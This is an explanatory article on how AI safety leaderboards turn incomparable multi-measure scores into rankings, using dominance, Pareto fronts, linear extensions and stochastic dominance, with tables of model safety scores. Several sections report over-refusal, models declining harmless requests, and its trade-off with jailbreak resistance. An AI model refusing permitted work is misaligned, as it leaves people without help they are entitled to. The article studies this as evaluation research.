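# Incomparable AI models and how safety leaderboards turn partial orders into rankings

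## Partial orders, total orders and model leaderboards

A leaderboard lists AI models from best to worst. Most leaderboards are based on several tests, and two models often do better on different ones. For example, one may resist attacks better while the other leaks less private information. The leaderboard still ranks one above the other. Order theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with comparisons, has exact terms for this step, and three invented models are enough to introduce them.

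Suppose a tester scores models A, B and C from 0 to 100 on three measures. Jailbreak resistance is how often attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules fail, and privacy is how often attempts to extract personal data fail. The third measure covers over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model answers, so that a higher number is better in every column.

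| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 95 |

Over-refusal needs its own column because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for safety, security and privacy, reports that a model can score 99.3 on safety alignment and still refuse one in three harmless queries.

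### Dominance and incomparability

Each row of the table is a model's profile, the list of its scores on all the measures considered. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A scores higher than B on every measure, so A dominates B.

A and C, however, are incomparable. A leads by 20 points on jailbreak resistance, but C leads by 10 on privacy and 15 on harmless requests, so neither dominates the other. B and C are also incomparable, which is more surprising. B looks weak because it loses to A on everything, but that doesn't determine how it compares with C, and B beats C by 15 points on jailbreak resistance.

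*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) applies the same definitions to optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. It compares three optimizers on final performance and speed across eight training problems. On one problem, the two criteria agreed on the order of only one pair, so the third optimizer was incomparable with both, the same pattern as in the invented example.

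Dominance uses only the order of the scores within each column, so it requires no weights for trading off a jailbreak against a privacy leak. Replacing 90, 85 and 70 in the first column with 3, 2 and 1 changes none of the comparisons. The result does depend on which columns the tester includes. Without the jailbreak resistance column, C dominates A and A dominates B, so the three models are totally ordered. Adding a column can remove dominance between two models, but it can never create dominance between two incomparable ones, because each still scores higher than the other in at least one of the original columns.

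### The order and its diagram

Write x ≥ y when profile x is at least as high as profile y on every measure. Mwafise (2024), in *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets*, gives the three properties that make such a relation a partial order:

- x ≥ x (reflexivity);
- if x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x and y are the same (antisymmetry);
- if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z (transitivity).

A total order has a fourth property: for any two items x and y, either x ≥ y or y ≥ x. A leaderboard without ties is a total order. The order on A, B and C is only partial, because the fourth property fails for two of the three pairs. Two different models with identical profiles are tied and share one place in the order.

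Mathematicians draw a partial order as a Hasse diagram. Better items go higher on the page, and a line joins two items when one is better than the other and no third item ranks between them. Here the diagram has A at the top, B below it, and a line joining them. C has no lines. A model D with scores of 80, 55 and 70 would go below B, with a line up to B. It would need no line to A, because the path through B already shows that A is better than D. C would still have no lines, since D beats it on jailbreak resistance.

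In November 2026, Rua, Mersha and colleagues published a diagram of this kind in *PerfArena*, covering the speed, energy use and memory use of AI-written code. They sorted 13 models into levels and drew an arrow from each model to those it directly dominates. They declined to compute a single score, arguing that the three metrics have no common unit and that phones and cloud servers have different requirements.

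The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. In the example these are A and C. For choosing among models with conflicting objectives, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard answer, the Pareto set, which is another name for the front. Any finite collection of models has at least one model on its front. To find one, we can start from any model, move to a model that dominates it if there is one, and repeat. Each move goes strictly upwards, so we never return to a model we have left, and with finitely many models we must stop at one that nothing dominates.

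The front is the set of models that no other model beats. If it holds several models, none of them is the best overall. A model on the front is also not necessarily better than one off it. For example, B is off the front only because A beats it, and C is on the front but is not better than B.

### Ties and the small-improvement test

Incomparable models differ from tied models in how they respond to a small change in score. A copy of A with the same scores is tied with A, but if the copy's privacy score rises from 70 to 71, it dominates A. Giving A the same extra point does not make it dominate C. A would then score 90 on jailbreak resistance, 71 on privacy and 80 on harmless requests, while C scores 70, 80 and 95, so C still leads on the last two. One more point would not make C dominate A either, because C needs 20 more points on jailbreak resistance.

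This test comes from philosophy, where it is applied to careers and works of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form. Suppose that neither of two things is better than the other, and that the first is then improved slightly. If the improved version is still not better than the second thing, the original two were not equally good. Joseph Raz's example from 1986 is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better does not seem to make it the better choice. Ruth Chang later named this the Small Improvement Argument. R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

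With careers, each premise is a judgement that somebody can reject. With profiles, anyone can read the premises off the table. (Whether neither model is then *safer* is a philosophical question, and one that makes sense only once somebody has said safer in what respect, as Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues about comparisons in general.)

If a small gain for one model still leaves neither model better, the test proves that the two were not tied. A small gain that does make one better doesn't prove that they were tied, because it can also decide between incomparable models. If C had scored 89 on jailbreak resistance, for example, one more point would have made it dominate A, although the two were incomparable before.

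Real scores contain noise, so exact ties are rare and testers often count small differences as ties. Rua and colleagues count any difference that is not statistically significant as a tie. On one of their two problem sets, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 share the top level because they do not differ significantly on any metric. A and C, by contrast, share a front because each does much better than the other on at least one metric.

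Counting near-ties as ties is sensible, but it can make dominance circular. Suppose three more models score 84, 82, 80 (P), 80, 84, 82 (Q) and 82, 80, 84 (R), and differences of up to two points count as ties. P beats Q by four points on the first measure and ties on the other two, so P dominates Q. By the same reasoning, Q dominates R and R dominates P. The relation is therefore no longer a partial order, and the front is empty. This cannot happen when exact scores are compared. *PerfArena* also claims that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting of the metrics. This is true for exact scores and positive weights, but under a tie rule it holds only if the differences counted as ties are really zero. With nearly all the weight on the second measure, for example, Q scores higher than P even though P dominates it.

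### From a partial order to a ranking

A linear extension of a partial order is a total order that keeps all of the partial order's rankings. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has at least one. For a finite set of models, we can build one by repeatedly choosing a model that no remaining model dominates, adding it to the end of the list, and removing it from the set. Such a model exists as long as any models remain, so the procedure lists every model, and it never lists a model ahead of one that dominates it.

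In the example, the procedure can pick either C or A first. If it picks C, A must come next because A dominates B, and the list is C, A, B. If it picks A, either B or C can come next because neither dominates the other, and the list is A, B, C or A, C, B. The partial order therefore has three linear extensions, and the table of scores is equally consistent with all of them. C is first in one, second in another and last in the third.

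The number of extensions grows quickly as fewer pairs can be compared. Mwafise lists six possible orders for four items when the only constraints are that 1 comes before 2 and 3 comes before 4. If no model dominates another, ten models have 3,628,800 possible orders.

A ranking can always be produced, so its existence is not evidence that the data contained it. It therefore matters how the ranking was chosen. Rodemann and Blocher, for example, contributed equally to their paper, but their names had to appear in some order. They explain in a footnote on the title page that "Total order was enforced by fair coin flip."

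Leaderboards do not flip coins. Often a set of weights does the selecting, and the three invented models show how much is up to it:

| Weight on jailbreak resistance / privacy / harmless requests | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 80.0 | 73.3 | 81.7 | C, A, B |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 82.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | A, C, B |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 87.0 | 81.5 | 73.5 | A, B, C |

Three weightings produce all three linear extensions, and C falls from first place to last even though no model's scores change. No set of positive weights puts B above A.

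Leaderboards produce a single ranking in three main ways. Some reduce each model's profile to a composite score, usually a weighted average, and sort the models by it. Others rank the models on each measure and merge the lists by a voting rule. A third group collects verdicts on which of two models did better and fits one strength to each model, as Elo ratings and the closely related Bradley–Terry model do. A ranking based on such verdicts need not be a linear extension of the partial order on safety profiles. If voters judge how much they like an answer, B can finish above A even when A is safer on every measure.

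### A short history of model leaderboards

All three routes were in use for language models before safety had its own leaderboard. In April 2018, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard that ordered systems by their average score. The average suited GLUE's purpose, which was to reward linguistic knowledge that carries over from task to task. If the tasks all measure one general ability, averaging the scores is a reasonable way to estimate it. It is much less obvious that tests of jailbreak resistance and privacy measure the same property.

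Stanford's HELM, released in November 2022, measured far more. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metric, including accuracy, and covers 98 of the 112 possible pairings of the two. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, which is how often a model outranks a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen scenario. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies this as a Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. This is the second route, and it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the table.

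Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, opened in 2023 and took the third. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*). Models are ranked by Elo ratings computed from the votes. Governments have since adopted the format. The French state's arena, documented in *compar:IA* (2026), has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025, with advice to treat the positions as indicative.

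Shared safety rankings came later, partly because developers had no common set of safety tests. In November 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cited a survey that had counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluations of the leading models used only 12 of them. Kaiyom and colleagues ran 24 models on five benchmarks and ranked them by the plain mean of their scores, so the HELM project went from combining rankings to averaging scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. They added that their results could not establish that any model was safe, since five benchmarks leave many risks uncovered.

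Coverage has widened since then, and by August 2026 Deniz and colleagues had evaluated more than 120 models on 46 tests. GPT-5 ranked first overall. It scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy, so neither model dominates the other and the two are incomparable.

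## How often one model beats another on every safety measure

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are only one incomparable pair. To find out how common such pairs are, we need scores for many models on the same measures. Deniz and colleagues provide them. They put 121 models through more than 5,000 test runs and grouped their 46 tests into nine measures:

- **Adversarial robustness:** accuracy on language tasks after small changes in wording designed to cause mistakes.
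- **Code security:** how often the model writes code without known vulnerabilities.
- **Fairness:** absence of stereotyping and of differences between demographic groups.
- **Hallucination:** factual accuracy and faithfulness to a given text.
- **Jailbreak resistance:** how often three kinds of jailbreak attempt fail.
- **Privacy:** how well the model protects personal data.
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness:** accuracy on text in an unusual style, such as Shakespearean English.
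- **Harmless requests answered:** the opposite of over-refusal.
- **Safety alignment:** how reliably the model handles plainly harmful requests safely.

Each measure is the plain average of its tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better. The overall score is the plain average of the nine measures. The team left the developers' content filters on and ran nearly every prompt once per model, in English only.

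Fixed rules, specialised classifiers or a general-purpose language model then marked the answers. The general-purpose marker was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was also one of the models being tested and came sixth. As a check, the team marked everything again with Google's Gemma3-27B, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. This makes a large bias unlikely, but because the scores range from almost 0 to almost 100, the two sets could still differ by several points.

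Many names on the leaderboard stand for a smaller or faster version of the model. For example, "GPT-5" is gpt-5-mini and "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5. The table below gives these versions in brackets. The team's last tests of models accessed through an online interface ran between 7 November and 21 December. The paper gives no year, but it must be 2025, because gpt-5-mini came out that August and the paper came out a year later. The scores are therefore more useful for studying how safety measures relate to each other than for choosing a model today.

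| Model | Jailbreak | Harmless | Align. | Privacy | Fair. | Halluc. | Code | Adv. | OOD | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (mini) | 90.2 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 (Flash preview) | 70.3 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 73.6 | 85.3 | 97.4 | 69.6 | 79.0 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
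| Claude-4.5 (Haiku) | 98.5 | 82.3 | 97.0 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 80.8 | 70.3 | 61.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemma4-26B | 72.7 | 82.3 | 97.3 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.9 | 72.4 | 98.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 80.1 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.8 | 91.5 | 97.4 | 84.7 | 61.6 | 74.9 | 77.1 | 67.2 | 86.2 | 76.9 |
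| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 87.7 | 74.5 | 97.5 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 65.9 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 99.2 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 73.1 | 74.1 | 69.2 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Grok 4 (Fast) | 73.2 | 88.3 | 97.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| Grok 4.1 (Fast) | 78.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
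| Claude-3.5 (Haiku) | 70.5 | 67.2 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 87.0 | 75.1 |
| Phi-4 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 99.0 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 58.4 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 87.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 84.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.8 | 78.7 | 86.6 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 66.1 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 47.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 74.4 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 67.6 | 88.6 | 74.0 |
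| Grok 3 (Mini) | 47.4 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 66.3 | 89.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.6 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 51.0 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 | 82.4 | 73.4 |

### Counting the ordered pairs

Deniz and colleagues note that no model leads on every measure, but they do not count how many pairs of models are ordered. The 20 models in their table form 190 pairs. Only two of these pairs are ordered, with Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-9B each dominating Qwen3.5-4B. The other 188 pairs are incomparable. Since Qwen3.5-4B is the only dominated model, the other 19 are on the Pareto front. Both ordered pairs are within one family, so no developer's model in the table beats another developer's on every measure.

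A model that has the highest score on any measure, with no ties, is on the front whatever its other scores are. Claude-3.5, for example, answers fewer harmless requests than any other model in the table, but no model dominates it because it has the highest safety alignment score, 0.3 points ahead of Phi-4.

Some pairs are incomparable only because of small gaps that may be noise. Qwen3.5-122B beats Qwen3.5-35B on eight measures and trails by 0.1 on the ninth. GPT-5 beats Grok 4.1 on seven and trails by 0.3 on the other two. If we ignore leads of one point or less, A dominates B when A leads by more than one point on at least one measure and B never leads by more than one point. Both pairs are then ordered, Qwen3.5-35B also dominates Qwen3.5-4B, and the number of ordered pairs rises from two to five. The number of models that no other model dominates falls to 17. A tolerance like this can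 make dominance circular, but it doesn't here. The tolerance changes little, since 185 pairs are still incomparable.

None of the 190 pairs is ordered if we compare models on individual tests instead of the nine averages. The two original ordered pairs become incomparable because Qwen3.5-4B scores 67.9 on ConfAIde, which measures agreement with people's judgements about privacy, while the 122B model scores 57.7 and the 9B model scores 60.1. The other pairs remain incomparable because a model with a higher average must score higher on at least one of the tests in that average.

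Averages also hide differences between models. Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 have almost the same average score for jailbreak resistance, but Claude-3.5 withstood 41% of attacks by a language model that keeps rewriting its prompt, while Gemini 3 withstood 20%. Against harmful requests written in cipher, Gemini 3 scored 96% and Claude-3.5 scored 72%.

Deniz and colleagues also publish the nine scores of 22 models with lower overall scores. Among all 42 models, one model beats the other on every measure in 39 of 861 pairs (4.5%), and 31 models are not beaten this way by any other. Three very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-1B, lose in 22 of the 39 pairs. Llama3.2-1B is also small and scores only 63.9 overall, but no model beats it on every measure. Only GPT-4o and Llama3.2-3B beat its privacy score of 86.2, and both are easier to jailbreak.

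### Why so few pairs are ordered

Dominance would be rare even if the nine measures had nothing to do with each other. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive how rare. Take two random models and d independent measures, and assume there are no exact ties. On each measure, the first model is ahead with probability 1/2. It is ahead on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, and so is the second. The probability that one of the two dominates the other is therefore

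2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

If the measures were independent and each model in a pair were equally likely to win on each one, the probability that one model beats the other on every measure would be 1/2 for two measures, 1/4 for three and 1/256 for nine. With nine measures, we would expect 0.74 such pairs among the 190 in the table, and there are two.

The same reasoning gives the expected size of the front. With nine independent measures, any one rival dominates a given model with probability 1/512. A model with 19 rivals is off the front with probability at most 19/512, or 3.7%, so we expect at least 19.2 of 20 models to be on it. A front of 19 is therefore about what unrelated measures would produce, and does not by itself show that safety measures conflict. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that, in artificial optimisation problems, under 5% of the options were on the front with two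 objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with 20.

Real measures are not independent. If a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, it is more common for one model to beat another on every measure. To estimate how common, suppose the gap between two models on each measure is the sum of a general gap, shared by all measures, and a specific gap for that measure. If all these gaps are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, any two measures have a correlation of 1/2. The first model is ahead on all d measures if the general gap, with its sign reversed, is smaller than every specific gap. That makes it the smallest of d + 1 independent numbers from one distribution, which happens with probability 1/(d + 1). Since either model could be the one ahead, the probability that one beats the other on every measure is 2/(d + 1), or one in five for nine measures.

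*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that when all the correlations are equal and positive, the chance that one model beats another on every measure falls roughly as a power of the number of measures, instead of halving with each new one.

The 4.5% among the 42 models lies between 0.4% for independent measures and 20% for this simple model. That fits the mixed correlations that Deniz and colleagues report. The correlation is 0.73 between code security and hallucination and 0.75 between the two kinds of robustness, but other measures are unrelated or negatively correlated.

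Choosing the top 20 by overall score has the opposite effect. The gap between two models' overall scores is the average of their gaps on the nine measures, so if the overall scores are equal, a lead on one measure must be offset by a deficit elsewhere, and neither model can dominate. The overall scores of the top 20 differ by at most 8.4 points. GPT-5, for example, leads Gemini 3 by 1.2 points overall, but the gaps on individual measures range from 19.9 points in its favour on jailbreak resistance to 7.9 against it on fairness.

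A model with a low score on one measure can reach the top 20 only if it does well on others. GPT-4o scored 51.4 on jailbreak resistance but made the top 20 partly because it scored 91.1 on privacy. The correlation between these two measures among the top 20, calculated from the table, is about −0.67, although privacy is only weakly related to most other measures in the full dataset. Selection probably doesn't fully explain the negative correlation, since five of the 20 are Qwen3.5 models that all combine very high jailbreak resistance with poor privacy.

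### Trade-offs between safety measures

Some measures conflict across the full dataset. Models that resist jailbreaks better tend to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). The correlation between safety alignment and answering harmless requests is weaker, at −0.22, and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. Deniz and colleagues call this tradeoff a "safety tax."

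*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse harmless requests. Developers train models to refuse harmful prompts, but those prompts also contain harmless cues, which a model can learn to associate with refusing. If many harmful prompts contain the word "kill", for example, the model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation, and there are clear exceptions. GPT-5, for example, scores 90.2 on jailbreak resistance and 87.9 on harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues describe Claude-4.5 as having one of the lowest scores for harmless requests, but eight models in their top 20 score lower.

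The size of the trade-off also depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester uses. gpt-oss-120B scores between 87 and 96 on three of the four over-refusal tests, but only 15 on OR-Bench, which consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Claude-3.5's refusal rate of "one in three" harmless queries is also an average across such tests. It refuses about 80% on OR-Bench but only 9% on XSTest, another set of harmless questions that sound unsafe.

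*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found no such relationship. Among 21 models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was −0.032. This is weaker counter-evidence than it seems, because with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which includes correlations as large as the one in aiXamine. Several of the models also complied with almost no harmful requests, which left little variation to correlate with refusals of harmless ones. But one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with only 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can do well on both.

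Developers can also reduce the conflict by changing how they train models. Safe-completion training bases the reward on how harmful and how helpful the answer is, rather than on whether the model refused a suspicious request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was safer than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and much more helpful. These are the developer's own results, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways, but the paper reports the same pattern in controlled experiments.

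Privacy makes models incomparable because it is mostly unrelated to the other eight measures, not because it conflicts with them. Its correlations with them average 0.13 in absolute value, and six are not statistically significant. The main exception is safety alignment, at 0.38. If one model dominates another on eight measures and we add an unrelated ninth, the weaker model is ahead on it half the time. Each unrelated measure therefore removes about half of the pairs in which one model dominates the other.

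GPT-5 scored 21.7 points lower than GPT-4o on privacy, and one test accounts for 21.6 of those points. The test, which makes up a quarter of the privacy score, uses 400 prompts to try to make a model reproduce email addresses from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. GPT-4o scored 99.5 and GPT-5 scored 11.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples, and they scored 93 and 8.5 when it contained five. The models are within two points of each other on each of the other three tests.

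The comparison is also between a mini model and a full-sized one, so it is good evidence that gpt-5-mini gives out more Enron addresses than GPT-4o, but poor evidence that privacy in general got worse between the two generations. Even without the Enron test, the two models would be incomparable because GPT-4o does better on harmless requests and safety alignment.

### When the measures are more alike

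We would expect measures to agree more if they all concern one kind of behaviour. Rua and colleagues used two problem sets, and on both, no other model's code significantly beat GPT-6 Astra's on speed, energy use or memory use. No model in aiXamine comes close to that. GPT-5 ranks first overall but leads on only one of the nine measures.

Models also rank fairly similarly on harmful requests about different subjects. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared how often five open-weight models complied with such requests in domains including trafficking and surveillance. All 21 correlations between the domain rankings were positive, averaging 0.68. The paper's estimate of the probability of this happening by chance is below one in two million, but that calculation treats the correlations as independent, although they all come from the same five models.

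Closer agreement between safety measures does not guarantee that one model is best on all of them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on ten domains, from misinformation to self-harm. An AI system wrote 25 prompts for each domain from a written policy and judged whether the answers complied with it. No provider led in every domain. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, but gave safe answers to only 45.5% of the prompts on privacy and impersonation. Command R had the lowest average, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

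Small differences in this study mean little. Contreras discarded 24 prompts that the AI judge had scored inconsistently, which left 20 to 25 per domain, so a single answer moves a score by four or five points. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models' averages differed significantly, even though the first and last were 34 points apart. This is partly because the test treated differences between domains as noise, and average scores ranged from 24% on privacy and impersonation to 96% on misinformation. Comparing models within each domain would have been more sensitive.

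The ten domains also leave out over-refusal. Contreras counted refusals as safe, so no model could have beaten one that refused everything. Claude Haiku 3.5, the leader here, answers the fewest harmless requests of any model in aiXamine's top 20.

The choice of tests matters most for models in the middle of a ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under several combinations of harm benchmark and scoring method. The safest and least safe models stayed roughly where they were, but those in the middle moved, and one finance model's rank varied by nine places. This fits the wider aiXamine table, where most of the ordered pairs involve a very weak model. But buyers are usually choosing between models that are closer together. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Riegler, 2026) describes a Norwegian public-sector purchase in which the choice was between Borealis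 and Gemma 3. Which was safer depended on the category of scenario and on how the evaluators measured risk.

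## Comparing models by the whole distribution of outcomes

Two models can be incomparable even on a single measure. A score for jailbreak resistance or privacy is an average over many answers, and models with similar averages can fail in very different ways.

Suppose a tester rates the harm in each answer, with 0 for a harmless one. Model F causes a small harm, rated 1, in 10% of its answers. Model S causes a severe harm, rated 8, in 1% of its answers. All their other answers are rated 0. The average harm per answer is 0.10 for F and 0.08 for S, so a leaderboard of averages would put S first. But F never causes a harm rated above 1, while S does in 1% of its answers.

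F causes ten times as many harms as S, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a harm of size 8 is more than ten times as bad as a harm of size 1. S is better for anyone who thinks the difference is less than that. Averaging the scores treats the larger harm as exactly eight times as bad.

### First- and second-order dominance

Economists have a way to compare distributions without fixing such a number. It is called stochastic dominance, and Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, applied it to language models. Let X and Y be the outcomes of two models, with higher values better. X first-order dominates Y if

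P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every t.

The dominant model is never more likely than the other to cause a harm of a given size or larger. Neither F nor S dominates the other, because F causes a harm of at least size 1 in 10% of answers and S in 1%, but only S causes harms above size 1.

If one model first-order dominates another, everyone who prefers less harm to more will prefer the dominant model, however they weigh large harms against small ones. That includes someone who thinks a harm of size 8 is barely worse than a harm of size 1. Because so many people would have to agree, first-order dominance ranks few pairs of models.

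Second-order dominance binds only people who are risk-averse, meaning that they consider each extra unit of harm at least as bad as the one before. They all think a harm of size 8 is at least eight times as bad as a harm of size 1. X second-order dominates Y if the area under its cumulative distribution is never larger:

∫ P(X ≤ x) dx ≤ ∫ P(Y ≤ x) dx, with both integrals running from −∞ to t, for every t.

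An equivalent condition is easier to check. One model second-order dominates another if the average harm in its worst 1% of answers is no higher than in the other's, and the same holds for the worst 2%, and so on up to all the answers. The average at each percentage is called the tail value at risk.

| Answers included | Average harm, F | Average harm, S |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1 | 8 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 1.6 |
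| Worst 8% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 0.8 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.08 |

F does better in the worst 5% and S does better in the worst 10%, so neither second-order dominates the other. Risk-averse people can therefore disagree about which model is better. Someone who thinks the large harm is nine times as bad as the small one prefers S, while someone who thinks it is eleven times as bad prefers F.

If S caused its large harm in 1.5% of answers instead of 1%, F would second-order dominate it. F would then cause only 6.7 times as many harms as S, so no risk-averse person would prefer S. F would still not first-order dominate S, because it would cause small harms more often.

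The last row of the table is the ordinary average, so a model with a worse average can't second-order dominate one with a better average. The first rows show that a model with a more severe worst case can't second-order dominate one with a milder worst case either. So when one model has the better average and the other has the milder worst case, the two are incomparable by both kinds of dominance.

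A common shortcut is to penalise a model for variable results, for instance by adding the standard deviation to the average harm. Nitsure and colleagues point out that this can contradict dominance. Suppose one model causes a harm of size 1 in every answer, and a second causes the same harm in 90% of answers and none in the rest. The second model is plainly better, but it gets a worse score: its average harm of 0.9 plus its standard deviation of 0.3 is 1.2, while the first model, which never varies, gets 1.

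### Relaxing dominance to get a ranking

Exact dominance has to hold at every level of harm, which is hard to establish from a limited sample. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far one model is from dominating another. For first-order dominance, they order each model's outcomes from worst to best and square the gap between the two models at each percentile. The violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap that comes from percentiles where the model being tested for dominance does worse. It is 0 when that model fully dominates and 1 when the other model does, and the ratios for the two directions add up to 1.

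In the worst 1% of answers, S does worse than F by 7, which contributes 7² × 0.01 = 0.49. In the next 9%, F does worse than S by 1, which contributes 1² × 0.09 = 0.09. The violation ratio for F dominating S is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.16, and the ratio for S dominating F is about 0.84. F is therefore the better model by this relaxed version of first-order dominance.

The second-order version compares running totals of harm, starting from the worst answer. Here the ratio is about 0.26 for S dominating F and 0.74 for F dominating S, so S is the better model. This is surprising for a method that is supposed to suit cautious people. S ranks higher because its running total is 0.02 lower than F's after the worst 10% of answers and stays 0.02 lower through the remaining 90%. This small difference counts at so many percentiles that it outweighs the severe tail. Both exact versions of dominance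 leave F and S unranked, and the two relaxed versions rank them in opposite orders.

One way to use the violation ratio is to say that one model dominates another when the ratio is below some tolerance. Nitsure and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. Under the second-order version, F and S would be incomparable at 0.08 and 0.25, and S would win at 0.4. A single tolerance that ranks many models consistently is difficult to find, so the team also averaged each model's violation ratio over all its rivals and compared the averages. They tested every pair for statistical significance and merged the results with a Borda count, so the method starts from partial orders but produces a total order.

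The main experiment compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions using eight automatic metrics of how well an answer matched the expected one. The analysis converted each score to a percentile among all the models' answers and combined the eight percentiles into one number per answer. Flan-T5, an early Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in every other ranking tested. Mean win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses, so a model with some terrible answers can still finish in the middle.

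As a check, the team compared their rankings with one based on ChatGPT's ratings of the answers, which stood in for human judgement. The rankings from second-order dominance agreed with it fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.75, but those from mean win rate did not. This is weaker evidence for second-order dominance than it seems, because the team had also used that method to turn ChatGPT's ratings into a ranking.

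They also ranked five open-weight models by how toxic their continuations of a prompt were. First- and second-order dominance gave the same order on the combined set of prompts, with MPT-30B best and Llama 2 70B worst. But the order changed when they scored the prompt and the continuation together instead of the continuation alone, with Falcon 40B rising from fourth place to second.

### Several measures at once

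The method of Nitsure and colleagues needs a weight for each metric before it can compare distributions. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, which compares classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on several measures and many data sets. They argue that a comparison should merge measures only if the problem supplies a way to do so, and should otherwise leave classifiers unranked when the evidence is unclear.

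The user first labels each measure as numerical or ordinal. On a numerical measure the size of a difference means something, as with accuracy. On an ordinal measure only the order counts, as with ratings of "slow", "medium" and "fast". The method then considers every utility function, meaning every way of giving each profile a single number for how good it is, that satisfies two rules:

- A profile that is at least as high on every measure gets at least as high a number.
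- One improvement counts for at least as much as another if its gain is at least as large on every numerical measure and, on every ordinal measure, it starts at least as low and ends at least as high.

For example, a ten-point gain in accuracy counts for at least as much as a five-point gain if the speed rating stays the same throughout. One classifier dominates another in this generalized sense if its average utility is at least as high under every utility function that satisfies both rules.

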